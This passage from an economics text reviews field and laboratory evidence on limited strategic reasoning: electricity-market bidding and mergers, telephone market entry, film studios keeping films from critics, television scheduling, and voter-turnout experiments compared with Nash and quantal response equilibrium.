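The test compares the hierarchy with perfect best response, which is easy to beat when half of the companies barely take part. *Discussion* (Xiao, 2016), which comments on a draft of the research for the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that the hierarchy had not been compared with other models of limited rationality. Xiao also asks what kind of mistake a vertical bid is. A company might hold wrong beliefs about its rivals, follow a rule of thumb, or be making a sensible choice in a situation more complicated than the model.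 The bids alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the model, a level-0 company has no beliefs about its rivals, so it describes neglect of the auction better than faulty reasoning about it.

### Training and mergers

Equilibrium is very hard to compute when each company chooses a whole bid schedule, but a hierarchy model can be solved by working out one best response after another. Hortaçsu and colleagues could therefore simulate changes to the market and calculate how they would affect the cost of producing balancing power.

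| Simulated change | Cost when the grid needs more power | Cost when it needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies reach the median company's level | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Three smallest reach the median company's level | −4.7% | −14.2% |
| Companies above the median reach the largest company's level | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest companies merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest companies merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
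| Two largest companies merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

The small companies have the least capacity, but improving their bidding helps most because they keep so much of that capacity out of the auction. Nearly all the saving comes from their own bids. If rivals do not notice the improvement and keep bidding as before, the first figure falls only from 7.0% to 6.2%.

Economists normally expect a merger to raise costs unless the merged company can produce more cheaply. Here the plants stay the same, and the only change is that the larger company's traders take over the bidding. Suppose the smaller company had a plant that could run at $30 but was offering none of its power. The traders will offer that power at slightly above cost, and the operator can then switch off a plant that costs $36 to run. The larger company also gains little market power, because a rival with a vertical schedule was not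 competing with it.

The median company does compete. Suppose a large company wants to sell 300 MW and its rivals offer 100 MW more for each dollar the price rises. The rule gives it a margin of 300/100, or $3. If it buys a rival that supplied 40 of those 100 MW, its margin rises to 300/60, or $5, and the operator buys more from costlier plants. For mergers between bigger companies, this loss of competition outweighs any improvement in bidding.

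The simulations change only how companies bid in the balancing auction, and they leave out the contracts that cover most sales. They also assume that the large company's bidding skill transfers completely to the plants it acquires. The simulated cost savings from a merger come entirely from better bidding, which small companies could also achieve by hiring a better trader or paying a larger company to bid for them.

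### Managers choosing telephone markets

Experience and training also seem to matter in a less technical decision. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition, and new companies had to choose which cities to enter while their rivals were choosing too. Many crowded into the same cities. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) used these choices to estimate the managers' strategic ability in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*.

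The data cover 234 medium-sized cities in 1998. In the average city, 25 companies had a licence to operate and two had entered. In the model, a level-0 company enters any city that would be profitable without competitors. A level-1 company expects every rival to behave that way, so it avoids the cities that look most attractive. Companies at higher levels make better guesses about how many competitors each city will have.

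Goldfarb and Xiao found that managers with more industry experience, a degree in economics or business, or a degree from a very selective college tended to enter cities with fewer competitors. They might have chosen those cities for other reasons, such as a specialised service that suited them. But companies whose managers had higher estimated ability were also more likely to survive, and those that survived had higher revenue. The ability estimates did not use data on survival or revenue.

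The evidence about colleges is less certain. In an earlier version of the research, from 2008, Goldfarb and Xiao found no link between the quality of a manager's university and the manager's ability.

Telephone company managers' measured ability was much higher in 2002 than in 1998. A wave of failures hit the industry between those years, and only 42% of the companies with licences in 1998 survived independently through 2002. Some managers may have learned, and some of the worst may have left. But few companies left the Texas power market, perhaps because a power plant that bids badly in a small auction can still earn money from its contracts. A telephone company that builds a network in an overcrowded city has no similar income to fall back on.

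### Four years to reach equilibrium

The Texas data end 18 months after the market opened, which may be too early to judge how well companies learn. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows a new British electricity market for six years.

Britain's grid operator has to keep the frequency of the power supply close to 50 hertz, and it pays some plants to stand ready to change their output within seconds. Until November 2005 it paid them a fixed fee. After that, companies set their own fee for each generating unit every month. The operator considered both the fee and how precisely each unit responded, so companies had to learn how sensitive it was to price and what their rivals would charge. The operator published all bids and the quantities it had bought, which gave companies plenty of data to learn from.

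Doraszelski and colleagues divide the six years into three phases. In the first, some companies experimented, some copied others and some left their bids unchanged for months. The head of energy management at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". The average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2 per megawatt-hour by early 2007. In the second phase, two stations cut their prices and took business from Drax, which had to cut its price too. When Drax raised its price for two months in late 2007, nobody followed, and it lowered the price again. By May 2009 the average was down to £4.8. In the third phase, from June 2009, the average stayed between £4.3 and £5.1, which is consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

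During the second phase, learning models predicted bids noticeably better than equilibrium did. In the best of these models, companies expected rivals to behave much as they had recently, and they used past sales to estimate how the operator would respond to price. In the third phase, equilibrium predicted bids about as well as the learning models did. The first phase was too erratic for either approach, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

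The British market took three and a half to four years to settle. The Texas data end when the Texas market was only as old as the British market was just after its price peak, so the Texas companies may have improved later. But it was the small companies that bid poorly in Texas, and the British evidence is mostly about large sellers, because the demand model covers units owned by the ten largest companies and groups the rest together.

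In the British case, Drax decided that the market deserved attention and in 2006 hired a trader to work only on that market. Its revenue there more than tripled within a year. Prices were rising at the time, so the increase was not all due to the trader.

In the NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, Ariel Pakes gives another reason to study how companies adjust as well as where they end up. A market may have several equilibria, and a realistic model of adjustment could help show which one the companies are likely to reach.

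### Teams against individuals

Field data can't separate the effect of being an organisation from the effects of money, staff and experience, but researchers can do so in experiments by having individuals and small teams play the same game.

Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter compared teams with individuals in the number-guessing game in 2005. Teams of three started no better than individuals, but they learned faster and earned more when competing directly against them. In the same year, David Cooper and John Kagel published an experiment in which a potential rival gets clues about an established company's costs from its output. Teams of two played more strategically than individuals. In the harder versions, they also did better than the better of two people working alone would be expected to do. If 30% of individuals can solve a problem, for example, a pair would have to solve it more than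 51% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of two random people can. When the payoffs changed, teams also carried over what they had learned, while individuals did worse than people new to the game.

Teams do not always help. Marco Casari, Jingjing Zhang and Christine Jackson gave teams the takeover problem, in which a buyer should realise that low offers attract only poor companies. Teams did better than individuals in a simple version and worse in a more difficult one. When members disagreed, the team usually adopted the middle proposal rather than the best one. The others can therefore outvote a member who understands the problem, and the same could happen to the only good trader at a power company.

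## Film studios and broadcasters

The Texas power companies bid against each other, but a film studio with a bad film plays mainly against its audience. Studio executives plan releases for a living, while most people choose what to see in a few minutes. A studio normally shows a film to critics well before it opens, so that reviews appear in time and advertisements can quote the good ones. Sometimes it keeps critics out until the film opens to the public, which is sometimes called a cold opening. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) used cold openings to test whether audiences draw the right conclusion from missing reviews.

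### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, each studio knows how good its own film is, and films earn more when people expect them to be better. Studios start by withholding every film below 50 from critics. People who realise this expect a withheld film to be a 25, the average of everything below 50. A studio with a film of 40 should now show it to critics, because people will learn from reviews that it is a 40 and would otherwise assume it is a 25. The same is true for every film above 25. Once those films are shown, the remaining ones average 12.5, so studios with films above 12.5 should show them too. The cut-off keeps halving until only the worst possible film is withheld.

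Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Like the elimination of high numbers in the guessing game, the argument is easy to follow but works only if each side trusts the other's reasoning at every step.

Unravelling can also stop early for reasons unrelated to limited thinking. If screenings for critics were expensive, studios with weak films would skip them. Reviews raise the perceived quality of a film at the cut-off q by q/2 points, so if a screening costs as much as c points are worth, studios hide every film below 2c. For a tenth of films to stay hidden, a screening would have to cost as much as five points are worth. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), each point on a 0-to-100 scale of critics' ratings goes with about 0.5% more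 revenue, so five points are worth about $600,000 to a film that takes $25 million. An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?* puts the cost of screenings in the thousands of dollars. Uncertainty about a film's quality is also an unlikely reason for silence, because studios nearly always show films to test audiences first.

### What hidden films earned

In a set of 1,303 widely released films, Brown and colleagues found that films withheld from critics before release ("cold-opened") took 10–30% more at the US box office than films critics had seen. This estimate controls for quality ratings, budget, number of cinemas, stars, genre and release date. If audiences had inferred quality correctly, there should have been no difference.

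Fans also seem to have been disappointed. On IMDb, they rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, out of ten, than reviewed films of similar quality, as one would expect if some people went only because they had overestimated the film. With reviews, they would have stayed at home and not rated it. The extra revenue was also smaller outside the US, especially in Mexico, where films usually open later and people can already read the American reviews.

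The timing of the premium fits less well. Critics' ratings of a cold-opened film appear by the Monday after it opens, so the benefit of hiding it should fade after the first weekend. But the 2013 article puts the premium at 20% for the opening weekend and 29% for total US revenue. In the earlier version, the researchers suggested that later audiences judge a film by its first weekend, so an undeserved success leads to more ticket sales. When they held first-weekend revenue constant, hidden films did about 3% worse afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. The same figures would appear if the hidden films had some appeal that the ratings miss.

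### Selection

Studios choose which films to hide from critics, so hidden films differ from the rest in ways that could affect revenue. Their budgets were about $25 million lower on average, and their stars were less well known. About 45% of them were horror or suspense films, compared with 14% of reviewed films. If horror fans ignore critics, a badly reviewed horror film will do well for its rating whether or not the studio hides it. Simply comparing hidden and reviewed films would then wrongly attribute the extra revenue to hiding, an error called selection bias. The data also include no acclaimed films that studios hid, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of hiding one.

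Brown and colleagues dealt with this by propensity matching. They estimated from 23 characteristics how likely a studio was to hide each film, then compared hidden films with reviewed ones that had been about equally likely to be hidden. The premium rose to between 35% and 55%. These figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large gaps, so the highest, 0.53, means 70% more revenue. Because the matched films were similar, the premium does not come from comparing cheap horror films with blockbusters.

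But matching can only correct for what researchers measure. An unusually good trailer would make an awful film look attractive, producing both the extra revenue and the disappointment. The researchers reasoned that studios would advertise such films more heavily, but found that heavy advertising went with lower revenue among hidden films. This evidence is indirect, since a good trailer doesn't need a large budget. Interviews with executives revealed no missing factor either.

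The estimates changed over time, partly because later versions of the research covered a longer period. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, reported a premium of 14–17% from 856 films. The earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?* reported 15%, also from 856 films, released up to June 2006. Later versions extended the data to the end of 2009, by which time studios were hiding films from critics much more often. For 2000–2005 alone, the 2013 article finds an opening-weekend premium of only 6%, indistinguishable from zero, and matching gives a slightly negative estimate. For 2006–2009 it finds 30%. The evidence that hiding films pays therefore comes mostly from 93 films released in those four years.

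### Two models of the audience

To explain both sides' behaviour at once, Brown and colleagues built a model in which the share of people who see a film is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(t − αE − βX))

where t is the ticket price, E is the quality people expect, X stands for the film's other characteristics, and α and β measure how much each matters. Reviews make E equal to the film's true quality. The studio compares the revenue it expects with and without reviews and picks the better option most of the time, with some noise.

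In the equilibrium version, E is 0 for every hidden film, as full unravelling implies. Hiding a film then always loses money, so studios do it only because of the noise.

The other version uses the cognitive hierarchy, in which people reason a limited number of steps. A zero-step person treats a hidden film as average and expects a 50. A one-step person realises that studios will hide films below 50 and expects a 25. A two-step person thinks the audience is a mixture of these two types. If people take 1.64 steps on average, that audience would expect 34.5 on average, so the two-step person reasons that studios will hide films below 34.5 and expects 17.2. With more steps, expectations settle at about 12.7 rather than 0, because people know that studios can still fool others.

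| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films hidden | 6% | 18% |
| Average rating of hidden films, out of 100 | 13 | 24 |
| Observed opening-weekend premium | 6% | 30% |
| Premium predicted by equilibrium | −10% | −8% |
| Premium predicted by the cognitive hierarchy | 11% | 18% |
| Estimated steps of thinking, audience | 1.6 | 0 |
| Estimated steps of thinking, studios | 100 | 5 |

The equilibrium version gets the sign of the premium wrong in both periods, and the hierarchy gets it right. The estimate of 1.6 steps for 2000–2005 is close to the usual laboratory estimate of about 1.5, but this means very little because its standard error is 9.9. In that period the hierarchy also fits the whole data set only slightly better than equilibrium, by about as much as two extra parameters might gain by chance. Its advantage in 2006–2009 is much too large to be explained by chance.

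For the period after 2005, the model predicts a premium of only 18% even if the audience takes no steps of thinking, the most naive behaviour it allows. The observed premium was 30%. Similarly, people in the takeover problem offered more than a fully cursed buyer would. Naivety may explain part of the premium, but something else probably raised the revenue of hidden films in this period.

The equilibrium version isn't quite an equilibrium either. In it, audiences expect the worst of every hidden film, but studios' choices are noisy, so the films they hide average 19 in the first period and 30 in the second. The model fitted much worse when the researchers let audiences expect those averages.

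### Do studios hide too few films?

If audiences assume a film hidden from critics would score 25, a studio should hide every film below 25, about a quarter of all films. If they assume 50, it should hide half. Studios hid 6% at first and 18% later. In the model, studios that hide so few films must believe that audiences think hard about missing reviews. This is why the estimated number of reasoning steps for studios is so high (the researchers capped it at 100). The researchers conclude that studios overestimated their audiences and hid too few films, but were learning. Brown concluded in 2008 that studios could earn more by hiding films more often.

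Executives do seem to understand why a studio would withhold a bad film from critics. Greg Basser, who ran Village Roadshow Entertainment Group, told the researchers that showing critics a bad film can only put people off seeing it.

The low numbers could also arise because some films gain more from hiding than others. The premium is an average over films that studios chose to hide, presumably because they expected hiding to help. Suppose a studio has ten bad films, and hiding would add $3 million to each of two but lose money on the other eight. If it hides only those two, the average gain is $3 million, yet hiding a third would lose money. The model can't allow for this because it assumes that two films with the same quality and characteristics gain the same amount from hiding. Studios also deal with the same critics year after year, and the researchers accept that concern for reputation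 may make studios reluctant to hide films.

It is harder to explain why audiences got worse. Their estimated reasoning fell from 1.6 steps to none as cold openings became common, when more practice should have made them suspicious. Brown and colleagues speculate that new, inexperienced viewers replace those who have learned, since people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of cinema tickets. Viewers also get poor feedback, because someone who sees a bad film may never find out that the studio kept critics away from it.

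### Disclosure in the laboratory

An experiment can remove the influence of trailers, stars and reputations. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender with private information decides whether to reveal it to a receiver. Suppose the sender in such a game holds a number from 1 to 5 and can show it or keep quiet, but can't lie. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high, and the receiver earns more for guessing accurately. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 will keep quiet, and the hidden numbers will average 1.5. Receivers who notice will lower their guess, and senders with a 2 will then gain by showing it. This unravelling ends in an equilibrium where every sender with a number above 1 shows it, and a sender with a 1 earns the same either way.

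In the experiment, senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence when they got no repeated feedback. This is better evidence of naivety than the film data because unmeasured appeal can't explain the result.

How much the senders withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. According to the model, the film studios badly misjudged their audience for years, despite having far more money at stake. Perhaps executives who spend their working lives on film releases find it hard to imagine how little other people think about them. It's also possible that the studios were right and that the model leaves out a disadvantage of withholding films from critics.

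How customers interpret silence also matters for regulation. Restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene ratings, hedge funds whether to report past earnings, and colleges whether their applicants' test scores reach the published rankings. If customers treat silence as bad news, good and middling sellers will reveal their quality without a law. Otherwise, there is a case for making disclosure compulsory.

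### Television schedules

Nash equilibrium ought to predict better when television networks compete for viewers than when film studios decide whether to withhold films from critics. A viewer only has to know which programme she would rather watch, not why a network scheduled it. Networks also get ratings for every programme, whereas a studio never sees what a withheld film would have earned with reviews.

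Goettler and Shachar (2001) estimated what US viewers liked from records of individual viewing, without deciding in advance which features of a programme mattered. They then calculated the networks' equilibrium schedules. The networks' actual strategies, such as how different they made their programmes from their rivals', were generally optimal. Goettler and Shachar attributed the remaining departures from the optimum to rules of thumb and possibly bounded rationality.

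*Estimating Product Characteristics and Spatial Competition in the Network Television Industry* (Goettler and Shachar, 2000), an earlier version, gives more detail. Based on the estimated preferences, programmes fell into four groups: sitcoms for older viewers, sitcoms for younger ones, realistic dramas and fictional dramas. Under the model, a network should show programmes that differ from its rivals' in each time slot, and similar programmes through the evening.

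A network can gain viewers by showing a different type of programme from its rival. Suppose that 60 of every 100 viewers will watch only sitcoms and 40 will watch only dramas. Two networks that both show sitcoms get 30 viewers each. If one of them switches to a drama, it gets 40 and its rival gets 60. A network also benefits from showing similar programmes through the evening, such as one sitcom after another, because viewers tend to stay with the channel they are already watching.

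Networks already did both extensively, but could have gone further. The 2000 version estimates how much each network's weekly ratings would rise if it rearranged its existing programmes.

| Network | Gain if it alone changes its schedule | Gain in equilibrium, when all respond |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 16% | 15% |
| CBS | 12% | 6% |
| NBC | 15% | 12% |

All three networks gain at once in the right-hand column, so the extra viewers must come from other channels or from people who weren't watching television. Networks sell advertising based on their ratings, so 12–16% is a large gain to miss. "Generally optimal" therefore describes the kind of schedule the networks chose fairly well, but their results less well.

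Some of the gap may come from the model, which evaluates the networks on a single week of viewing. Networks may also have scheduling reasons that don't appear in viewing records, such as keeping a series where its fans expect it.

### Friday nights

*The Weekend Effect in Television Viewership and Prime-Time Scheduling* (Yeo, 2016) covers 27,696 programmes on the four main US networks between 1999 and 2009. Because the same series often moved between days, Yeo could separate the appeal of a programme from the appeal of the day. In the model, reshuffling the networks' weekly schedules lowered ratings in most cases. This suggests that the networks had little to gain from rearranging their programmes, though Yeo used the result mainly to check the estimates of viewers' habits. If networks schedule well, a model of viewers that predicts large gains from rearranging their programmes is probably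 wrong.

That reasoning assumes the networks are competent. So does much other research on broadcasters, including work on local television news that treats rival stations' programme choices as the outcome of a game with complete information. Such studies can measure what viewers want, but they can't show whether the companies are in equilibrium.

The networks followed regular habits. They mostly showed comedies and reality programmes between 8 and 9 in the evening and crime dramas after 10. In 66% of cases they kept a series on the same day of the week for a whole season. These habits may well be good, since the mix of viewers changes during the evening.

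Friday is the doubtful case. The average programme had a rating of 5.4% of households on Fridays and 4.7% on Saturdays, compared with 7–8% on other weekdays. Yeo estimates that people's weekend plans account for only a third of this fall, and that the rest comes from the networks' decision to put weaker programmes on those nights. In what people in the business called the "Friday night death slot", only 23% of new series got a second season, compared with 36% of all series.

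This can be sensible, because a strong programme is worth more on a night when more people are watching. But if every network does this, Friday viewers get little worth watching, and one network might do well by giving them something better. An earlier study by Kenneth Wilbur found that viewers liked watching on Thursdays and Fridays, which makes the Friday schedules look like a mistake. The study covered only four weeks, though, and Yeo argues that short data sets can't separate the effect of the day from the effect of the programmes. The networks' choice looks better in the longer data.

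Networks also have to decide when to show advertisements. Viewers can switch channels during a commercial break, but they have less reason to if the other channels are showing advertisements too. *Network competition and the timing of commercials* shows that in equilibrium all networks take their breaks at the same time, and finds this pattern in data from the four US networks. It also finds that the breaks drift apart as programmes go on, because the networks can't always coordinate.

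## Voters deciding whether to turn out

In a two-candidate election, one more vote changes the result only if the other votes leave the candidates tied or the voter's own candidate exactly one behind. Voting takes time, so someone whose only reason to vote is to influence the result should nearly always stay at home. Millions of people vote anyway. This paradox of turnout goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and political scientists have often taken it as a sign that game theory is no use for studying voters.

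### When a vote is worth its cost

Let π be the chance that one person's vote is decisive, B the benefit to her if her candidate wins rather than loses, and c her cost of voting. A vote that breaks a tie turns an even chance of winning into a certain win. A vote that makes a tie turns certain defeat into an even chance. Either way it is worth half of B, so she should vote if

πB / 2 > c

The size of π depends on how close the election is and how much people know about it. If a million voters each toss a fair coin, the probability of a tie is 0.08%. If each instead has a 51% chance of voting for one particular candidate, it falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Real voters never know the split that exactly. If a constituency casts 50,000 votes and the leader's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 48% to 53%, π is about 1 in 2,500. A person should then give up $10 worth of time to vote only if the result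 is worth more than $50,000 to her.

Few people have that much at stake personally, but they may care about others. If a policy would be worth $1 to each of 100,000 people, a complete altruist has $100,000 at stake. In an electorate ten times as large, π would be about a tenth as high, but ten times as many people would benefit, so the altruist's expected benefit from voting would stay about the same. *Altruism and Voting* presents a game-theoretic model in which altruism produces substantial turnout however large the electorate grows. The result typically fails if voters know the key proportions in the population, because the chance of a tie then shrinks much faster than the number of beneficiaries grows.

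Purely selfish voters would not all stay at home, because if nobody else voted, a single vote would decide the election. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal therefore analysed turnout as a game in the 1980s. In their 1985 version, voters know their own cost of voting but not other people's. In equilibrium, each party has a cut-off, and its supporters vote if their cost is below it.

### Elections in the laboratory

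The costs and benefits of voting are almost impossible to measure for real voters, so Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation*, set them themselves. They divided participants into a larger and a smaller party. Members of the winning party earned 105 tokens and members of the losing party 5, while everybody earned 55 after a tie. Each participant privately drew a voting cost between 0 and 55 tokens, with all values equally likely. The instructions avoided the language of elections. Participants chose X (voting) or Y (abstaining), and the cost of voting was a bonus they received only if they chose Y.

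The smallest electorate had one minority voter and two majority voters, and its equilibrium is easy to check. If the 100-token difference between winning and losing counts as 1, costs run from 0 to 0.55. Suppose majority members vote 64% of the time. The minority voter is then decisive unless both of them vote, so π = 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. Her cut-off is half of that, 0.295, and 54% of possible costs lie below it. A majority member is decisive unless the other majority member votes and the minority voter doesn't, so π = 1 − 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.71. The cut-off is therefore 0.35 and turnout is 64%, as assumed.

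The other electorates had 9, 27 or 51 voters. In close contests the larger party had one more member than the smaller one, and in lopsided contests it had twice as many. The theory predicts that turnout falls as the electorate grows, rises as the contest gets closer and, except in the three-voter game, is higher in the smaller party, whose supporters are more likely to be decisive. The table shows turnout in 1,500 elections, from Merlo and Palfrey (2013), *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*. The last two columns give predicted turnout for both parties together. The QRE column uses λ = 7, the value estimated from the whole experiment.

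| Smaller v larger party | Smaller party | Larger party | Everyone | Nash | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 6 | 44% | 40% | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 v 5 | 48% | 45% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| 9 v 18 | 38% | 28% | 31% | 24% | 28% |
| 13 v 14 | 39% | 36% | 37% | 30% | 35% |
| 17 v 34 | 33% | 27% | 29% | 18% | 24% |
| 25 v 26 | 39% | 36% | 38% | 24% | 30% |

All three predictions held, except that turnout barely changed between the close contests with 27 and 51 voters. In a later experiment, Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) again found the effects of closeness and of being the underdog. They also found that winner-take-all elections draw more voters than proportional ones when the parties are evenly matched, and fewer when one party is clearly ahead. In another experiment, Großer and Schram (2008) showed that opinion polls raise turnout, especially when they reveal equal support for both sides.

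Equilibrium predicts the direction of each change in turnout well but not its size. In the 17 v 34 contest, it predicts that 21% of the smaller party and 17% of the larger one will vote, according to Llavador and Oxoby (2016) in *Experiments in Political Economy*, but 33% and 27% did. In the three-voter game, by contrast, majority members voted less often than the predicted 64%.

### How noise gets people to the polls

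A quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which people choose better options more often but not always, predicts errors in both directions. With B set to 1, the chance that someone with cost c votes is

1 / (1 + e^(λ(c − π/2)))

where λ is precision. Take a person with a cost of 0.1 in an election so large that π is practically zero. A perfect calculator never votes. At λ = 7 this person votes with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or 33%, because the loss from voting is small. Now take a majority member in the three-voter game with a cost of 0.2. Half of π is 0.35, so a perfect calculator always votes, but at λ = 7 the probability is only 74%. Noise therefore raises turnout where equilibrium turnout is low and lowers it where equilibrium turnout is high.

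QRE at λ = 7 accounts for the small excess in the nine-voter elections but only about half of the excess in the 51-voter ones, where a lower λ would fit better. When Merlo and Palfrey ignored individual costs and fitted only turnout, they got a λ of about 4. Their predictions for 9, 27 and 51 voters were then 44%, 35% and 32%, against 44%, 34% and 33% in the data. The two estimates probably differ because a single λ has to describe both how sharply people respond to their own costs and how often they vote when it is pointless.

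Levine and Palfrey argue that QRE can also explain substantial turnout in very large elections. If the average voter values the result at 100 times the cost of voting, QRE with λ = 7 predicts turnout of about 48%. Turnout in American presidential elections from 1970 to the early 2010s was between 49% and 55% of the voting-age population.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. When π is zero, the formula gives slightly less than 50% for anybody whose cost is small compared with the benefit, whatever else is true of the election. It can't give more than 50% for anybody whose cost is positive, yet turnout in Taiwan's presidential elections between 1996 and 2012 was 74% to 83%. The calculation also assumes that noise grows in proportion to the election's stakes. If the average cost of a real vote instead weighed as heavily on people as the average laboratory cost of 0.275 did, predicted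 turnout would be 13%.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, include a sense of civic duty that varies from person to person among the possible sources of the noise in QRE. If duty is the source, QRE describes how it combines with incentives but treats the reason people vote as noise.

People might also vote because they overestimate their chance of casting the deciding vote. John Duffy and Margit Tavits tested this in 2008 by asking participants in a voting game how likely a close result was. Participants did overestimate the likelihood, though by less as they gained experience. But they voted less often than their own estimates justified, so exaggerated beliefs do not explain why turnout is high.

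### Four theories and a hidden cost

Duty, altruism and noise are hard to tell apart because they can all produce the same turnout figures. Merlo and Palfrey fitted four theories of turnout to the laboratory data, treating the highest possible voting cost as unknown, and checked which theory's estimate matched the true value of 0.55.

In the instrumental theory, people vote only to influence the result. In the altruistic theory, they also count the benefit to the rest of their party. In the expressive theory, they get some satisfaction from the act of voting. In the ethical theory, they follow the cut-off that would be best for their party if all its supporters followed it. All four theories included logit noise.

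| Theory | Estimated highest cost (true value 0.55) | Standard error | Payment needed to raise turnout from 37% to 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Altruistic | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Expressive | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Ethical | 5.90 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

The ethical theory overestimates the cost of voting by a factor of more than ten. It assumes that each voter chooses the highest cost at which they will vote as if choosing for the whole party, and changing that cut-off for 25 people at once can easily swing a 51-person election. At the true costs, the theory predicts very high turnout, and it fits actual turnout only if voting costs up to six times as much as winning is worth. A government that relied on it would offer each voter 1.43, which is more than anybody's true cost, and nearly everyone would vote. The altruistic and expressive theories recover roughly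 the right cost, but their estimates of altruism and satisfaction are indistinguishable from zero, so they add nothing to the instrumental theory here.

Ordinary measures of fit clearly separate at least two of the theories. The ethical theory's log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, was 18.5 points lower than the instrumental theory's with the same number of parameters. Merlo and Palfrey say such measures could not have separated the theories, because all four reproduced average turnout at each size of electorate to within about two percentage points. Their test is still useful, because you cannot tell from a small loss of fit that the policy advice will be wrong by a factor of eleven.

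Evidence from real elections favours the ethical model. Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin (2004) applied one to local referenda in Texas on the sale of alcohol, and it reproduced most features of the data. In 2008, they and Andrea Moro applied an instrumental model to such referenda. It predicted turnout well, but it predicted closer results than the real ones. Laboratory participants who choose between X and Y for tokens have no cause to believe in and no duty to perform, so it is unsurprising that a theory of duty does badly there. Merlo and Palfrey's test is therefore weak evidence about why people vote in real elections, though it is good evidence that noisy self-interest describes their participants.

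### A replication with too many voters

Even in the laboratory, noise alone does not always explain turnout. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter elections with 108 students at National Taiwan University. Before learning their actual cost of voting, participants named the highest cost at which they would vote, and the computer then voted or abstained for them.

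| Voters | Nash | QRE | QRE with a bonus for underdogs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller party, 3 v 6 | 41% | 42% | 52% | 52% |
| Larger party, 3 v 6 | 37% | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Smaller party, 4 v 5 | 46% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| Larger party, 4 v 5 | 45% | 47% | 48% | 52% |

Closeness and underdog status again had the predicted effects, but turnout was too high in every row. Plain QRE can't explain this by adding noise, because noise pulls turnout towards 50% and three of the four groups were above that. Experience didn't help either, since participants' cut-offs drifted slightly upwards over the 50 rounds, away from equilibrium.

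The round-by-round cut-offs suggest a reason. After a win or a tie, members of the smaller party raised their cut-off by about 4 tokens, but members of the larger party did not. Kuo and Wang infer that people enjoy upsetting a favourite. They added this enjoyment to the model as a bonus for the smaller party, and the best-fitting value was about 17 tokens, on top of the 50 that a decisive vote earns. Members of the larger party then vote more too, because higher turnout by the smaller party makes their own votes more likely to matter.

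Adding the bonus improves the fit far more than chance would explain, but Kuo and Wang thought of it after seeing the data, and the model still underpredicts both parties' turnout in close contests. Naming a cut-off in advance may also have changed behaviour. That probably does not fully explain the high turnout, because turnout also exceeded the Nash prediction in four training sessions where people just chose whether to vote. Four sessions are too few to be sure.

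### Standing for office and volunteering

The formula for turnout works for any decision in which each person either takes part or stays out. Goeree and Holt apply it to candidates. Suppose three people are each deciding whether to run for office. Running is worth 1, or 0 if all three run, and staying out is worth 0.91. If each of the others runs with probability p, running is worth 1 − p² on average. In equilibrium this equals 0.91, so p is 0.3. Noise raises p, but never above 0.5. If staying out is worth only 0.36, the equilibrium p is 0.8, and noise lowers it.

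In this class of games, QRE always lies between the Nash prediction and one-half, so participation further from one-half than Nash predicts would contradict it at any λ. In an experiment by James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale (1995), groups of 20 people chose whether to enter markets with room for between 1 and 19 of them. More people than the equilibrium number generally entered when that number was below half the group, and fewer when it was above half, as QRE predicts. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts the same pattern, so these data do not show whether noise or limited reasoning is responsible.

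The theory does better than Nash equilibrium on the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group of N gains B if at least one person pays a cost C, for example by casting an unpopular veto. In equilibrium each person volunteers with probability

p = 1 − (C/B)^(1/(N−1))

so that volunteering and waiting for somebody else are equally good. The chance that nobody volunteers is (C/B)^(N/(N−1)), which rises with N. A larger group is therefore more likely to fail. In 1995 Axel Franzen ran the game once per participant with C at half of B.

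| Group size | Volunteers, Nash | Volunteers, observed | Chance of no volunteer, Nash | Chance of no volunteer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 101 | 1% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

People in larger groups volunteered less often, but still far more often than Nash equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt prove that with any noise in people's choices, the chance that nobody volunteers goes to zero as the group grows, because each person keeps some minimum probability of volunteering. The top two rows don't fit QRE, though, which allows at most 50% of people to volunteer in a pair or a group of three. Franzen observed 65% and 58%. Unless those figures are due to chance, some people volunteered because they wanted to help.

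### Jurors who must agree

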